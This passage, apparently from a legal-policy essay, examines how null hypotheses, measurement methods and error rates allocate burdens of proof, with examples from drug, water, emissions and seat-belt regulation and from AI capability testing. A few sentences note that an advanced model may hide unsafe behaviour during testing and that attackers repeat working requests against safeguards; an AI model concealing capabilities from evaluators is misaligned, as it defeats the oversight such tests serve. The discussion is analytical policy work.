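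Delay can have the same effect as a strict screen. The Baytril case took nearly five years, and *Superbug Me* (Briceno, 2012) cites work that attributes bills in Congress to the slowness of FDA withdrawals. Other antibiotics never reached the second stage. In 1977 the FDA proposed to withdraw approval for some uses of penicillin and tetracyclines in animal feed, and manufacturers asked for hearings. The FDA never held them and dropped the proposals in 2011. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in 2014 that the FDA did not have to continue the proceedings. A statute could prevent this by setting a deadline for the hearing and restricting the product if the deadline passes, but a company with a safe product would then suffer for the agency's delay.

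## Writing the burden into the statistical test

Whoever bears the burden of persuasion has to reject the null hypothesis, so a rule that prescribes a statistical test assigns that burden even if the rule doesn't mention it. If the null hypothesis is reversed, so that the product is presumed unsafe or non-compliant, the maker bears the burden.

The choice of null hypothesis also determines who gains from weak evidence. Suppose the AI test described earlier had 20 tasks instead of 200, with the limit still at 50 percent and alpha at 5 percent. If the government must prove that a model is above the limit, it needs at least 15 successes to restrict it. The test would catch a dangerous model with a true success rate of 60 percent only 13 percent of the time, compared with about 86 percent with 200 tasks. A developer that controls the test therefore gains by keeping it short. If the developer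 must prove that the model is below the limit, it needs 5 successes or fewer. A harmless model with a true rate of 40 percent would pass 13 percent of the time with 20 tasks and about 86 percent with 200, so the developer has a reason to pay for the longer test.

### Why "no significant difference" does not prove safety

A study can fail to find a difference because none exists, or because the study was too small or too noisy to detect one that does. Suppose researchers test whether an AI model helps novices with a dangerous laboratory procedure by comparing 25 novices who use the model with 25 who work without it. Even if the model doubles the success rate from 20 to 40 percent, a test at the 5 percent level will miss the difference more than half the time. "No significant difference" in such a trial is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe.

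Generic drugs raise the same problem. The maker of a generic must show that its pill delivers about as much of the drug to the blood as the original. In the 1980s many companies still tested the null hypothesis of no difference, and claimed equivalence if the result was not significant and the study had an estimated power of at least 80 percent to detect an important difference.

Schuirmann (1987), a statistician at the FDA, showed in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* that this method can penalise better studies. In one example, differences of up to 20 units are unimportant. A study that finds a difference of 10 with a standard error of 6 counts as proof of equivalence, because 10 is not significantly different from zero. A more precise study that finds the same difference with a standard error of 2 does not count, because 10 is now significant. Yet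 the second study is much better evidence that the true difference is below 20.

### Two one-sided tests

The method that Schuirmann recommended is an equivalence test, whose null hypothesis is that the difference is larger than a stated margin. Let μT be the average for the new product, μR the average for the reference product, and θ1 and θ2 the lower and upper limits of an acceptable difference. The hypotheses are:

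Null: μT − μR ≤ θ1 or μT − μR ≥ θ2

Alternative: θ1 < μT − μR < θ2

The company must reject both halves of the null hypothesis, each with a one-sided test at the chosen alpha. If D is the observed difference and SE its standard error, the test statistics are (D − θ1)/SE and (θ2 − D)/SE. Both must reach the critical value, about 1.81 for a 12-person study with an alpha of 5 percent. With limits of −20 and 20, the precise study above gives statistics of 15 and 5, so it proves equivalence. The noisy one gives 5 and 1.67, so it narrowly fails to prove equivalence.

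A confidence interval gives the same result. With an alpha of 5 percent, the company succeeds only if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies between the limits. The interval is 90 percent because it leaves out 5 percent at each end. Using two tests does not raise the risk to 10 percent, because a product can be beyond only one limit at a time and must pass both tests.

For generics, the FDA and many other regulators apply this method to a ratio. In a typical study, each volunteer takes both versions at different times, and the company measures the total amount of drug in the blood and its peak concentration. For each measure, the 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the generic to the original must lie between 80 and 125 percent. These limits are reciprocals, so if one product delivers 80 percent as much as another, the other delivers 125 percent as much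 as the first.

The rule does not let a company sell a generic that it knows delivers 20 percent less, because the whole interval has to fit within the limits. Suppose a generic averages 93 percent of the original, and each person's readings vary by about 30 percent from dose to dose. The generic passes with 24 volunteers, because the interval runs from about 80.4 to 107.6 percent, but fails with 12, because the interval widens to about 75 to 116 percent.

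### Reversing the null hypothesis for waste water

US factories and sewage works need permits to discharge waste water into rivers. A mixture of chemicals can be toxic even if each one is within its own limit, so some permits also require a test on living things. A laboratory puts water fleas, young fish or other organisms in diluted waste water and compares their survival, growth or reproduction with that of a control group in clean water. Traditionally, the null hypothesis was that the waste water was harmless. Alpha, the chance of wrongly finding harmless waste water toxic, was set at 5 percent, but the EPA set no limit on the chance of missing a toxic discharge.

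EPA's *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System Test of Significant Toxicity Implementation Document* (2010) offered regulators an alternative, the Test of Significant Toxicity. Its null hypothesis is that the organisms in the waste water do no better than a fixed fraction of the control group's result. The fraction is 75 percent for chronic tests, which often measure growth or reproduction, and 80 percent for acute tests, which measure deaths. The discharger passes only if the data reject this hypothesis. A single one-sided test is enough, because it is not a problem if the organisms do better than the control group.

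Alpha now limits the consumer's risk, the chance that a discharge exactly at the toxicity limit passes. The EPA was willing to accept a risk of up to 25 percent. It also wanted to limit the producer's risk, the chance that an acceptable discharge fails, to 5 percent for a discharge with only a 10 percent effect, at least in laboratories with ordinary precision. For each type of test, it chose the lowest alpha, from 5 percent upwards, that met this goal. Alpha was set at 5 percent for sea urchin fertilisation, 20 percent for water flea reproduction and 25 percent for the growth of fathead minnows, a small fish.

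The following invented results show how the two methods differ. In each case the water fleas in clean water produce an average of 25 young, and the new test uses an alpha of 20 percent. The standard deviation measures how much individual fleas vary.

| Average young in waste water | Standard deviation | Fleas per group | Traditional test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5 (10% fewer) | 2 | 10 | Fail | Pass |
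| 21.25 (15% fewer) | 10 | 10 | Pass | Fail |
| 21.25 (15% fewer) | 10 | 20 | Pass | Pass |
| 18 (28% fewer) | 10 | 10 | Pass | Fail |

The traditional test fails the first discharge because the laboratory was precise enough to detect a small effect. It passes the last one, whose effect is nearly three times as large, because the data are noisy. The new test reverses both results. In the middle rows, the discharger turns a failure into a pass by testing twice as many fleas.

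Results from real wastewater follow the same pattern. EPA's *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System Test of Significant Toxicity Technical Document* (2010) compares the methods on tests with fairly typical precision. In 58 tests where minnows grew 10 to 15 percent less than the control group, 98 percent failed under the traditional method and none failed under the new one. In water flea tests with an effect of the same size, 18.7 percent failed under the traditional method and 6.2 percent under the new one. When the effect on fleas exceeded 25 percent, all 303 tests failed under the new method and 95.2 percent failed under the traditional one.

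The new test's design guarantees that perfect score. It must fail any sample in which the fleas produce less than 75 percent as many young as the control group, because such data cannot support a claim that the true figure is above 75 percent. The risk is that a toxic discharge happens to produce a mild result and passes. A discharge with a true effect of 25 percent still passes about one flea test in five and one minnow test in four.

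The new method was slightly stricter overall in 409 water flea tests of Californian rivers and other surface waters, failing 25.7 percent of them compared with 21.5 percent under the traditional method. But reversing the null hypothesis does not always make a test stricter. In precise minnow tests, EPA found that the new method passed more samples with a 25 percent effect than the old one did, because its alpha was so high. A regulator that moves the burden to the maker and also relaxes the standard of proof may reduce protection.

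Moore and Moore (2013) object that the reversed test produces more false failures when the organisms vary a lot. The EPA's simulations support them. When a flea test is noisier than about three-quarters of those in the EPA's records, a discharge with only a 10 percent effect fails about a quarter of the time. The EPA answers that dischargers can test more animals. In one simulation of a survival test on minnows with a 10 percent effect, using four tanks per group instead of two cut false failures from 33 to 5 percent. The discharger has to pay for the extra tanks, although it isn't to blame for how much fish vary. Under the traditional method, however, extra tanks only made a discharger more likely to fail, so it had no reason to pay for better evidence.

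### Two tests for genetically modified crops

European food regulators use both kinds of null hypothesis for the same product. Since 2013, EU rules have required a company seeking approval for a genetically modified crop to grow it at at least eight sites, beside several commercial varieties and a conventional counterpart with a similar genetic background. The company then measures nutrients, natural toxins and other characteristics.

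A difference test compares the modified crop with its conventional counterpart, and its null hypothesis is that the two are the same. An equivalence test compares the modified crop with commercial varieties, and its null hypothesis is that the crop falls outside their normal range. The limits of that range come from the variation among the commercial varieties in the trials.

Both tests are needed. The difference test works at the 10 percent level, so if a company measured 60 compounds in two identical crops, about six would appear to differ. The equivalence test shows whether such a difference is large compared with the variation in food that people already eat. A crop might contain significantly more of a vitamin than its counterpart but still be well within the commercial range. If a compound shows no significant difference but also no proof of equivalence, the trial may have been too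 imprecise to show either.

The European Food Safety Authority, which assesses the applications, also grades the strength of the evidence for equivalence. If the whole confidence interval lies inside the limits, the crop is equivalent for that compound. If the interval crosses a limit but the best estimate is inside, equivalence is "more likely than not". If the interval crosses a limit and the best estimate is outside, non-equivalence is more likely than not. If the whole interval is outside, the crop is not equivalent. The two middle grades resemble a preponderance standard, and the outer two resemble a much stricter one. The regulator gets more information from this scale than from a pass or fail.

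### Who sets the margin

An equivalence test protects people only if its margin is sensible. With a wide enough margin, a company can prove with 99 percent confidence that a harmful product is "equivalent" to a safe one. Schuirmann thought experts in medicine and drug behaviour, not the statistician, should set the margin. Setting the margin means deciding how much harm is acceptable, which data cannot determine.

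According to documents from the California Water Boards, the EPA's draft set alpha at 5 percent for every type of waste-water test and varied the margin. After an outside peer review, the final version set one margin for all chronic tests and another for acute tests, and varied alpha instead. The final version seems better, because a river needs the same protection whichever species the laboratory uses, and a high alpha makes it plain that the test will miss more toxic discharges. Under the draft, a noisy method could have led to a looser definition of harm.

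Taking the margin from data, as the European crop rules do, makes it less arbitrary but still leaves a choice. The company proposes which commercial varieties to grow and must justify its selection. A more varied selection produces wider limits, which the modified crop can meet more easily.

An agency also needs legal authority to change the test. California required the EPA's new method statewide, and a sewage district and two associations of dischargers sued. The state water board argued that federal regulations control how laboratories produce toxicity data but not how anyone analyses them. The California Court of Appeal disagreed in *Camarillo Sanitary Dist. v. State Water Resources Control Bd* (2025). The regulations name two accepted ways of expressing the result, and the EPA had recommended its new test only in guidance, so California could not use it for federal discharge permits.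 The court noted that states may adopt more protective methods, but the board had not defended the test on that ground. Ettinger (2025) reports that the California Supreme Court agreed in November 2025 to hear the case. Whatever it decides, a regulator who wants to reverse a null hypothesis would be safer doing so in a binding regulation.

### How much evidence the maker needs

Suppose a developer must prove that an AI model's true success rate on dangerous tasks is below 50 percent. With an alpha of 5 percent, the number of tasks that gives it an 80 percent chance of succeeding is approximately:

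n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is the limit, 0.5, and p₁ is the model's true rate. The normal-curve values 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5 percent alpha and the 80 percent power.

| True success rate | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 37 |
| 40% | 153 |
| 45% | 617 |
| 49% | About 15,500 |

A model at 49 percent complies with the rule, but its developer could seldom run a test large enough to prove it. In practice, then, a reversed null hypothesis sets a stricter limit than the written one, by an amount that depends on the number of tasks in the test. A drafter who wants to allow models at 45 percent should check that a test of over 600 tasks is feasible.

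Showing that failures are rare takes many more trials. Suppose the developer must prove that a safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. A safeguard that fails exactly once in 1,000 attempts has probability 0.999ⁿ of passing n independent trials without a failure. This probability first drops below 5 percent at 2,995 trials, so the developer needs that many without a failure. When the limit is small, dividing 3 by it gives nearly the same number of trials.

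A zero-failure test often rejects good products. A safeguard that fails once in 2,000 attempts is twice as good as the rule requires but passes only 22 percent of the time. One that fails once in 10,000 passes 74 percent of the time. A longer test of 4,742 trials that allows one failure has the same 5 percent consumer's risk, and the once-in-10,000 safeguard would pass it 92 percent of the time. The developer must choose between the tests in advance, because starting with the short test and switching to the long one only after a failure raises the consumer's risk to about 7.6 percent.

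### Certified limits on AI failure rates

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a test of this kind for AI systems. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure rate and, with advice from the developer, the range of conditions that the test must cover. The developer must then show that an upper bound on the system's failure rate does not exceed the acceptable rate. This is a permission rule with a reversed null hypothesis. The test requires only the system's outputs, so an outside body could repeat it without access to the system's internal workings.

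Their example is a car's automatic emergency brake, which uses a camera to recognise pedestrians. The tester takes images that the system classifies correctly and alters each one many times to imitate glare, a scratched lens or an ageing sensor. For each altered image, the tester records the confidence score the system gave its most likely wrong answer. The tester then fits a normal curve to each original image's scores to estimate how often such changes would cause a mistake, averages the estimates over all the images, and uses Hoeffding's inequality to add an allowance for chance.

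The example has no test data, and its target looks out of reach. Levy and Perl borrow aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours and ask for 99 percent confidence. Hoeffding's inequality would then require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take 73 years to test at a billion images a second. Counting failures directly would require about 4.6 billion trials without a failure, still impractical for most physical tests. Even for a limit of 1 in 1,000 at 95 percent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.5 million trials, compared with 2,995 failure-free trials under direct counting. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and could keep safe systems off the market. The choice of formula can therefore add to the maker's burden even when the null hypothesis and alpha stay the same.

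The normal curve is also a weak basis for claims about very rare events, because it can fit the common results well and still be badly wrong about the extreme ones that matter here. In a check on a language model, the method estimated that the model would withstand 94.44 percent of small typing errors, and the true figure was 94.61 percent. The gap of 0.17 percentage points is small enough for many purposes, but it is 1.7 million times as large as a one-in-a-billion limit.

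The two rates also use different units. The aviation limit applies to an hour of operation, while the test measures mistakes per image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so one mistake per billion images would be about one every 9,300 hours. A single misread image may not stop the car from braking, but the certificate would need to include an explanation of how one rate translates into the other. Because the tester starts with images the system already classifies correctly, the result also leaves out pedestrians the system misses in ordinary conditions.

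All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. Suppose a developer tests a language model's safeguards with 300 harmful requests, each written in ten different wordings, for a total of 3,000 trials. If the model always treats the ten wordings alike, only 300 of those trials are independent. Finding no failures would then prove a failure rate below about 1 in 100, rather than the 1 in 1,000 that the developer might claim.

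Real cases usually lie between these extremes. If tasks come in groups of m and the correlation within a group is ρ, then n tasks provide about as much evidence as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the 617 tasks in the table are equivalent to about 220 independent tasks, and the developer would need about 1,730 to match 617 independent ones. Wording does affect current systems. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes of format made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time. A tester should therefore estimate the correlation from the results instead of assuming that it is zero.

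The trials must also resemble actual use. Suppose a safeguard fails once in 10,000 ordinary requests but once in 20 requests in a rare language. If that language makes up 1 percent of the test, the overall failure rate is about 0.6 per 1,000, which meets a limit of 1 per 1,000. But if it makes up 10 percent of real requests, the rate in use is about 5 per 1,000. Running more trials would not correct this error, just as it would not correct for a set of tasks that is too easy.

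Deliberate misuse is harder still to represent. An attacker looks for a request that works and then repeats it, so a failure that random testing would find once in a million trials could happen every time. Levy and Perl exclude attacks from their certificate, along with conditions outside the agreed range. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, adds that an advanced model may hide unsafe behaviour during testing. Navaie treats aviation's one-in-a-billion figure only as an analogy, because AI lacks the accident records and well-defined types of failure that would give such a number meaning. Navaie also argues that no finite set of tests can establish the overall safety of a general-purpose system.

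That argument counts against a general certificate of safety, but a narrower claim can still hold. If a tester draws tasks at random from a published description of one kind of use, and the model behaves as it would outside the test, 2,995 successes with no failures support an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate for that use. The developer who bears the burden of proof should have to justify both conditions as well as report the score.

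## Settling who chooses the measurement method

Two parties can run the same tasks on the same AI model, make no arithmetical mistakes, and still reach opposite conclusions, each with strong statistical evidence. Suppose the limit is again a 50 percent success rate. The developer gives the model 200 tasks with a simple prompt and no tools, and it scores 40 percent. That shows with more than 99 percent confidence that the rate is below the limit. The government's testers then run the same tasks but give the model web search, a place to run code and more working time. It scores 60 percent, which shows with equal confidence that the rate is above the limit.

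A standard of proof deals only with random error. Raising the standard from a preponderance to 95 percent confidence shifts the cut-off on this test by 5.8 points, while the change of method shifts the score by 20 points every time. The party that chooses the method may therefore win regardless of which side bears the burden of persuasion. US courts and agencies have faced this problem with factory chimneys, seat belts and waste water.

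### One official method, or any credible evidence

Many US air pollution limits come with a reference test, an official procedure for measuring emissions from a particular type of source. In *United States v. Kaiser Steel Corp.*, a federal court in California held that the EPA could prove a violation of one such limit only with the reference test. *The Clean Air Act's Credible Evidence Rule*, a law review article from the late 1990s, describes the decision as a severe restriction on the EPA's enforcement powers.

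An exclusive method protects companies from surprise, because they can run the same test themselves. It can also leave the public with a large consumer's risk. Suppose a plant exceeds an hourly limit for 1 percent of the year, or about 88 hours. A one-hour official test at a random time has a 1 percent chance of catching a violation, and a smaller chance if the company picks the hour. A monitor in the chimney might record all 88 hours, but under an exclusive rule its readings could not be used to prove a violation.

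The EPA ended this restriction in February 1997. Its *Clean Air Act Credible Evidence Rule Finalized* (1997) lists continuous monitoring data, engineering analyses and witness testimony among the evidence that can now show whether a plant is breaking a limit. Companies can use it too. According to FindLaw's *EPA Issues Credible Evidence Air Rule*, a company that passes the reference test does not have to collect more data unless other information contradicts the result.

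EPA (1997) insisted in the rule's preamble that it was changing only what evidence could be used, not the stringency of any limit. Industry groups replied that a limit written with occasional tests in mind becomes stricter once every hour counts. They also had little idea what evidence they might face, because the rule does not define or limit "credible evidence", as the D.C. Circuit observed in *Clean Air Implementation Project v. Environmental Protection Agency*. The court dismissed their challenge in 1998 as premature. Both sides had a point. If the limit applies to every hour, the plant in the example was always breaking it, but its chance of being caught has risen from about 1 percent to near certainty.

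Under the regulation, the official reference test still defines the quantity. Other evidence counts if it is relevant to whether the plant would have complied had someone performed that test. A company should not lose merely because a different method produces higher numbers.

The EPA does not appear to have repealed or substantially amended the rule since. In May 2026 it restored a separate defence for excess emissions during malfunctions and unexpected events, as Bloomberg Government's *EPA Restores Industry Liability Shield for Emissions Violations* (2026) reports. This defence excuses some excess emissions but does not limit how anyone may prove them.

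### Fair notice of the test

Sometimes a rule prescribes a test but omits a setting that determines the result. The US standard for seat belt anchorages requires them to withstand a pull that rises to 3,000 pounds over 30 seconds and stays at that level for ten seconds. The tester applies the force through a metal block that represents a human pelvis, but the standard did not specify where on the seat to place the block.

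Chrysler placed the block against the seat back, and its 1995 Cirrus and Stratus cars met the standard. A laboratory working for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, placed the block further forward, and an anchorage failed at 2,829 pounds. Chrysler repeated the test with the block forward and got similar results, so the parties disagreed only about which measurement counted. A trial court ordered Chrysler to recall about 91,000 cars.

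The D.C. Circuit reversed the recall order in *United States of America v. Chrysler Corporation* (1998). A company must be able to identify with "ascertainable certainty" what an agency expects before the agency can penalise it, and the court considered a recall as serious as a fine. NHTSA relied on a 1991 notice that cars must pass under every test condition a standard leaves open. The court found the notice too general because it did not mention the test block. NHTSA's own diagram showed the block against the seat back, and the agency had run the test that way.

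Under the fair notice requirement, gaps in an official method count against the agency. Drivers bear the risk until the agency fills the gap, which gives it a reason to write the settings down. The ruling was limited, because NHTSA can also recall cars that have a safety defect, whether or not they meet a standard, but it had not claimed that these cars had one. Vagueness seems to count less against an agency when companies need its permission, as the Supreme Court's ruling on flavoured e-cigarettes suggests.

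NHTSA's presumption might have worked if the standard had stated it clearly. An AI rule could similarly require a model to stay within the limit under every combination of tools and prompts on a published list. This would catch models that are dangerous only with the right tools, but it would also increase the producer's risk. If the government tries ten set-ups, each test has a 5 percent alpha, and the results are independent, a model whose true rate is exactly at the limit in all ten will fail at least one test about 40 percent of the time. Testers can avoid this by using one batch of tasks to find the strongest set-up and a fresh batch to measure the model with it.

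### Errors in a company's own measurements

Companies that discharge wastewater under a federal permit must measure it themselves and report the results. These reports often become the main evidence against the companies. Two federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether a company can later argue that its own report was wrong.

In *Sierra Club v. Union Oil Company of California* (1987), an environmental group sued over 76 apparent permit violations at a refinery near San Francisco, most of them recorded in the company's own reports. Union Oil blamed seven on sampling errors, and the trial court excused it. The Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that a company may not use sampling error to contradict its own report of a violation. It reasoned that Congress wanted to avoid long factual disputes, and that citizens' groups could not safely sue on public reports if the company might hold private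 information that undermined them. Above all, the court thought the defence would reward "sloppy laboratory practices". The Supreme Court vacated the decision because of a new ruling on when citizens may sue, but the Ninth Circuit reinstated it, including the part on sampling error, in *Sierra Club v. Union Oil Co. of California* (1988).

The steelmaker Allegheny Ludlum had better evidence. In 1996 it split waste-water samples between its own laboratory and two outside ones, and its own laboratory found significantly more zinc. The outside laboratories also got high results when they analysed samples that Allegheny had already treated with chemicals, so the company blamed a contaminated treatment chemical. After replacing that chemical, it reported no more zinc violations. The trial court refused to allow the defence, reasoning that the law put the risk of inaccurate reports on the company.

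The Third Circuit disagreed in *United States of America v. Allegheny Ludlum Corporation* (2004). A report of a violation meets the government's burden of production, but the government must still persuade the jury that the discharge broke the permit. The company must therefore produce evidence of a laboratory error, but it does not have the burden of persuading the jury that one occurred. Earlier trial courts in the same region had spoken of a "heavy burden" on the company, which is hard to reconcile with this ruling, though they were probably right that speculation about errors is not enough.

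The two courts differed partly about what the penalty was for. The Ninth Circuit treated accurate reporting as essential to the system and held companies responsible for their reports. The Third Circuit pointed out that the government was seeking penalties for polluting a river, and that the law punishes bad monitoring separately. It also limited its ruling to errors that overstate pollution. A company has no reason to exaggerate its violations, but it might gain from understating them and blaming the laboratory if caught.

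The Third Circuit's approach seems fairer, but it gives companies a reason to look for mistakes only in the results that hurt them. Suppose a discharge is exactly at its limit, so that half of all samples measure above it by chance. If the company retests only those samples and reports the second reading, the share of samples reported as violations falls from 50 to 25 percent. For a discharge one standard error above the limit, the share falls from 84 to 71 percent. A rule could prevent this by requiring a company that finds a fault to correct every result the fault affected, including the favourable ones.

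Random laboratory error needs a different remedy. Koorse (1989), in an article based on a speech for an association of electricity companies, argued that the Constitution requires the EPA to allow for this variation when it writes its rules. This allowance works like a guard band in the company's favour and avoids arguments about chance in every case. It would not have helped with a chemical that pushed every zinc reading upwards.

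### How test settings change AI scores

AI tests have many more settings than a seat belt test. Testers usually run a model inside a scaffold, software that organises the model's work and connects it to tools. They also limit how many tokens, or small pieces of text, the model may read and write. The scaffold, the token limit and the number of attempts can all affect the score.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on five models, using questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 percentage points, but the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by only 6. Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but the results did not support this. The simplest scaffold also used somewhat different tools,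 so how the scaffolds organised the work may not explain the whole difference.

Even the 28-point gap for Opus depends on how one counts the runs that a software fault interrupted, most of which used the two more elaborate scaffolds. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. Starace also cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model solved 33 percent of a set of programming tasks when the researchers made little effort to bring out its abilities, and 62.2 percent when they made much more.

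McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute studied computing budgets by giving models far more tokens than testers usually allow (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). The table shows the average gains across six models.

| Test | Usual token limit | Larger limit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert knowledge (Humanity's Last Exam) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
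| Advanced mathematics (FrontierMath) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Command-line tasks (TerminalBench) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems. On a separate set of 71 hacking puzzles, all ten models tested were still improving as they approached the limit of 50 million tokens, so their scores are only lower bounds on what they could do. Newer models usually did better with large token budgets, so a limit that seems generous when a legislature adopts it may later be too low to show much of what models can do.

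Letting a model submit more than one answer also raised its score on Humanity's Last Exam, by 25.2 points when software marked each answer right or wrong and by 9.3 points when it did not. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, where an attacker can see whether the code worked, but less so for open-ended expert questions. Without feedback, the score also depends on which answer counts, because a model may find the right answer and then abandon it.

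The number of separate attempts can matter even more. If a model solves a task in 20 percent of independent attempts, it has about an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten. If the limit is 50 percent, this model is well below it when the rule counts single attempts and far above it when the rule counts any success in ten. To stay below 50 percent over ten attempts, the model would need a success rate below about 6.7 percent per attempt.

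This calculation does not apply directly to an average over many tasks, because a model can also average 20 percent by always solving one task in five and never solving the rest. Ten attempts would then leave its score at 20 percent. Most models probably fall somewhere between. When McFadyen and colleagues divided a fixed token budget among ten shorter attempts, the average score rose from 41.7 to 60.6 percent on Humanity's Last Exam but only from 62.5 to 65.3 percent on FrontierMath. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one.

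The right count for a rule depends on the harm. Someone who can easily repeat an attack needs only one success, so the rule should allow many attempts. If each failure uses up scarce materials or alerts the police, the success rate on a single attempt is more informative. The token limit involves a similar choice, since a high limit shows what a well-funded group could do and a low one shows what almost anyone could do.

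### What an AI rule must fix in advance

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) argue that a common limit on AI abilities needs a shared measurement procedure. Companies often rely on private tests, so outsiders struggle to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. The paper's proposed threshold for hacking ability specifies a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. One attempt at each of 200 tasks could therefore require 20 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, the test would cost $100,000, or $1 million with ten attempts per task.

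A rule that depends on a test score should settle at least the following before anyone runs the test:

- the version of the model, and whether its safeguards are switched on
- the prompts, scaffold and tools, and the online service that runs the model
- the limits on tokens and time for each attempt
- the number of attempts, the feedback after each one, and which answer counts
- how testers select the tasks and grade the answers
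- how to count runs that crash and answers that the grading software cannot read
- who runs the test, and what kind of error justifies running it again

Small details on this list can affect the result. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), the grading software could not read 3 percent of one Gemini model's multiple-choice answers when the model ran through one online service, and 0.6 percent when it ran through another. For tests of whether a model resists harmful requests, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing several attempt limits in advance and reporting the result at each, along with the methods used to attack the model and judge its answers.

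Publishing the settings gives developers fair notice, but publishing the tasks would let them train a model on the answers or teach it to fail them. An agency could publish the settings and sample tasks but keep the real tasks secret. It could also borrow from the EPA's rule on credible evidence by defining the success rate with the official test but allowing other evidence of what that test would have shown. A developer's internal results could then help prove a violation even if the model had passed an official test by luck.

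The official settings will also go out of date as models and scaffolds improve. To give fair notice, an agency should probably apply new settings only to later tests, but this leaves a model that passed under the old ones on the market. One solution is to give the agency a separate recall power, like NHTSA's power over defective cars. The agency could then act against a model it could show to be dangerous in use, even if the model had passed the official test.

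## Getting a test admitted: known error rates

Agreeing on a method does not guarantee that a court will hear the result. In US trials, the judge first decides whether evidence is admissible, meaning whether the jury may consider it. For a scientific test, the judge assesses whether the method is reliable, and the jury decides how much the result proves. If the judge excludes the test, a party with no other evidence fails to meet its burden of production and loses before trial.

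The plaintiffs in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) lost in this way. Two boys born with limb defects sued the maker of Bendectin, a drug their mothers had taken for morning sickness. More than 30 published studies had found no link, so the boys' experts relied on animal experiments, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of the published data. The trial judge excluded this evidence because scientists in the field did not generally accept such methods. The Supreme Court ruled that general acceptance could not be the only test, and told judges to consider several factors:

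- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and has done so
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential rate of error, and whether standards control how people use it
- whether scientists in the field generally accept it

The appeals court then excluded the boys' evidence again under the new approach. The Supreme Court called its list flexible and set no maximum error rate, so a judge may admit a method whose error rate is high or unknown.

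### Who must show that the method is reliable

Admissibility has its own burden and standard of proof. Under *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses*, as amended in 2023, the party offering an expert must show the judge that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony will help the jury, is based on enough data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied. The same standard applies in criminal cases, so a prosecutor can introduce a fingerprint match after persuading the judge that the method is probably reliable, but must still prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

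The preponderance standard already applied before the amendment. In *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, Capra (2024) explains that many judges had ignored it, treating insufficient data or a misapplied method as a weakness for jurors to consider. Capra is the reporter, or chief drafter, of the committee that proposes changes to the federal evidence rules. Under the amended text, a judge who finds the arguments about reliability evenly balanced should exclude the expert's testimony.

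Capra first drafted a stricter rule for forensic experts, who compare things such as fingerprints or bullets. It would have required empirical studies showing that the method was repeatable, reproducible and accurate. The committee rejected it, partly because it overlapped with Rule 702 and did not define "forensic". The official note to the 2023 amendment instead advises judges to get an estimate of the error rate "where possible", and tells forensic experts not to claim complete certainty if their method is subjective.

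### Evidence that comes straight from a machine

Rule 702 clearly covers an expert who relies on AI, but it may not cover a police officer who runs a face recognition program and reports the result without knowing how the program works. In August 2025 the committee published a proposed Rule 707, which would have applied the Rule 702 tests to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert.

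The proposal has stalled. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and some saw no need for a rule yet. In May 2026 the committee narrowed the draft to artificial intelligence but decided not to publish it, preferring to consult technical experts first. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee's October meeting opened with a panel on deepfakes, which are the subject of a separate draft (Brinsa, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, 2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the whole project.

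The revised draft is still a useful guide to what a court might ask. The draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system produced its output. In exceptional cases, a party could rely on other proof, such as validation studies showing a low error rate. The draft note suggests checking whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether they did so in circumstances similar to those of the case.

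The law professor Jeffrey Bellin favors extending the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what someone else told them, to statements by AI. He argues, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), that the exceptions to that rule would separate good AI evidence from bad. The committee doubts that hearsay law fits, because the remedy in hearsay law is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. An error rate from a well-designed study seems a better substitute for cross-examination than a hearsay exception written for human speakers.

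### What a known error rate requires

Measuring an error rate requires cases with known answers, so researchers give examiners samples of known origin and count the mistakes. Scientists call this a black-box study because it measures the examiners' answers but not how they reached them. In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) argued that such studies are the only way to validate a method that depends on human judgement.

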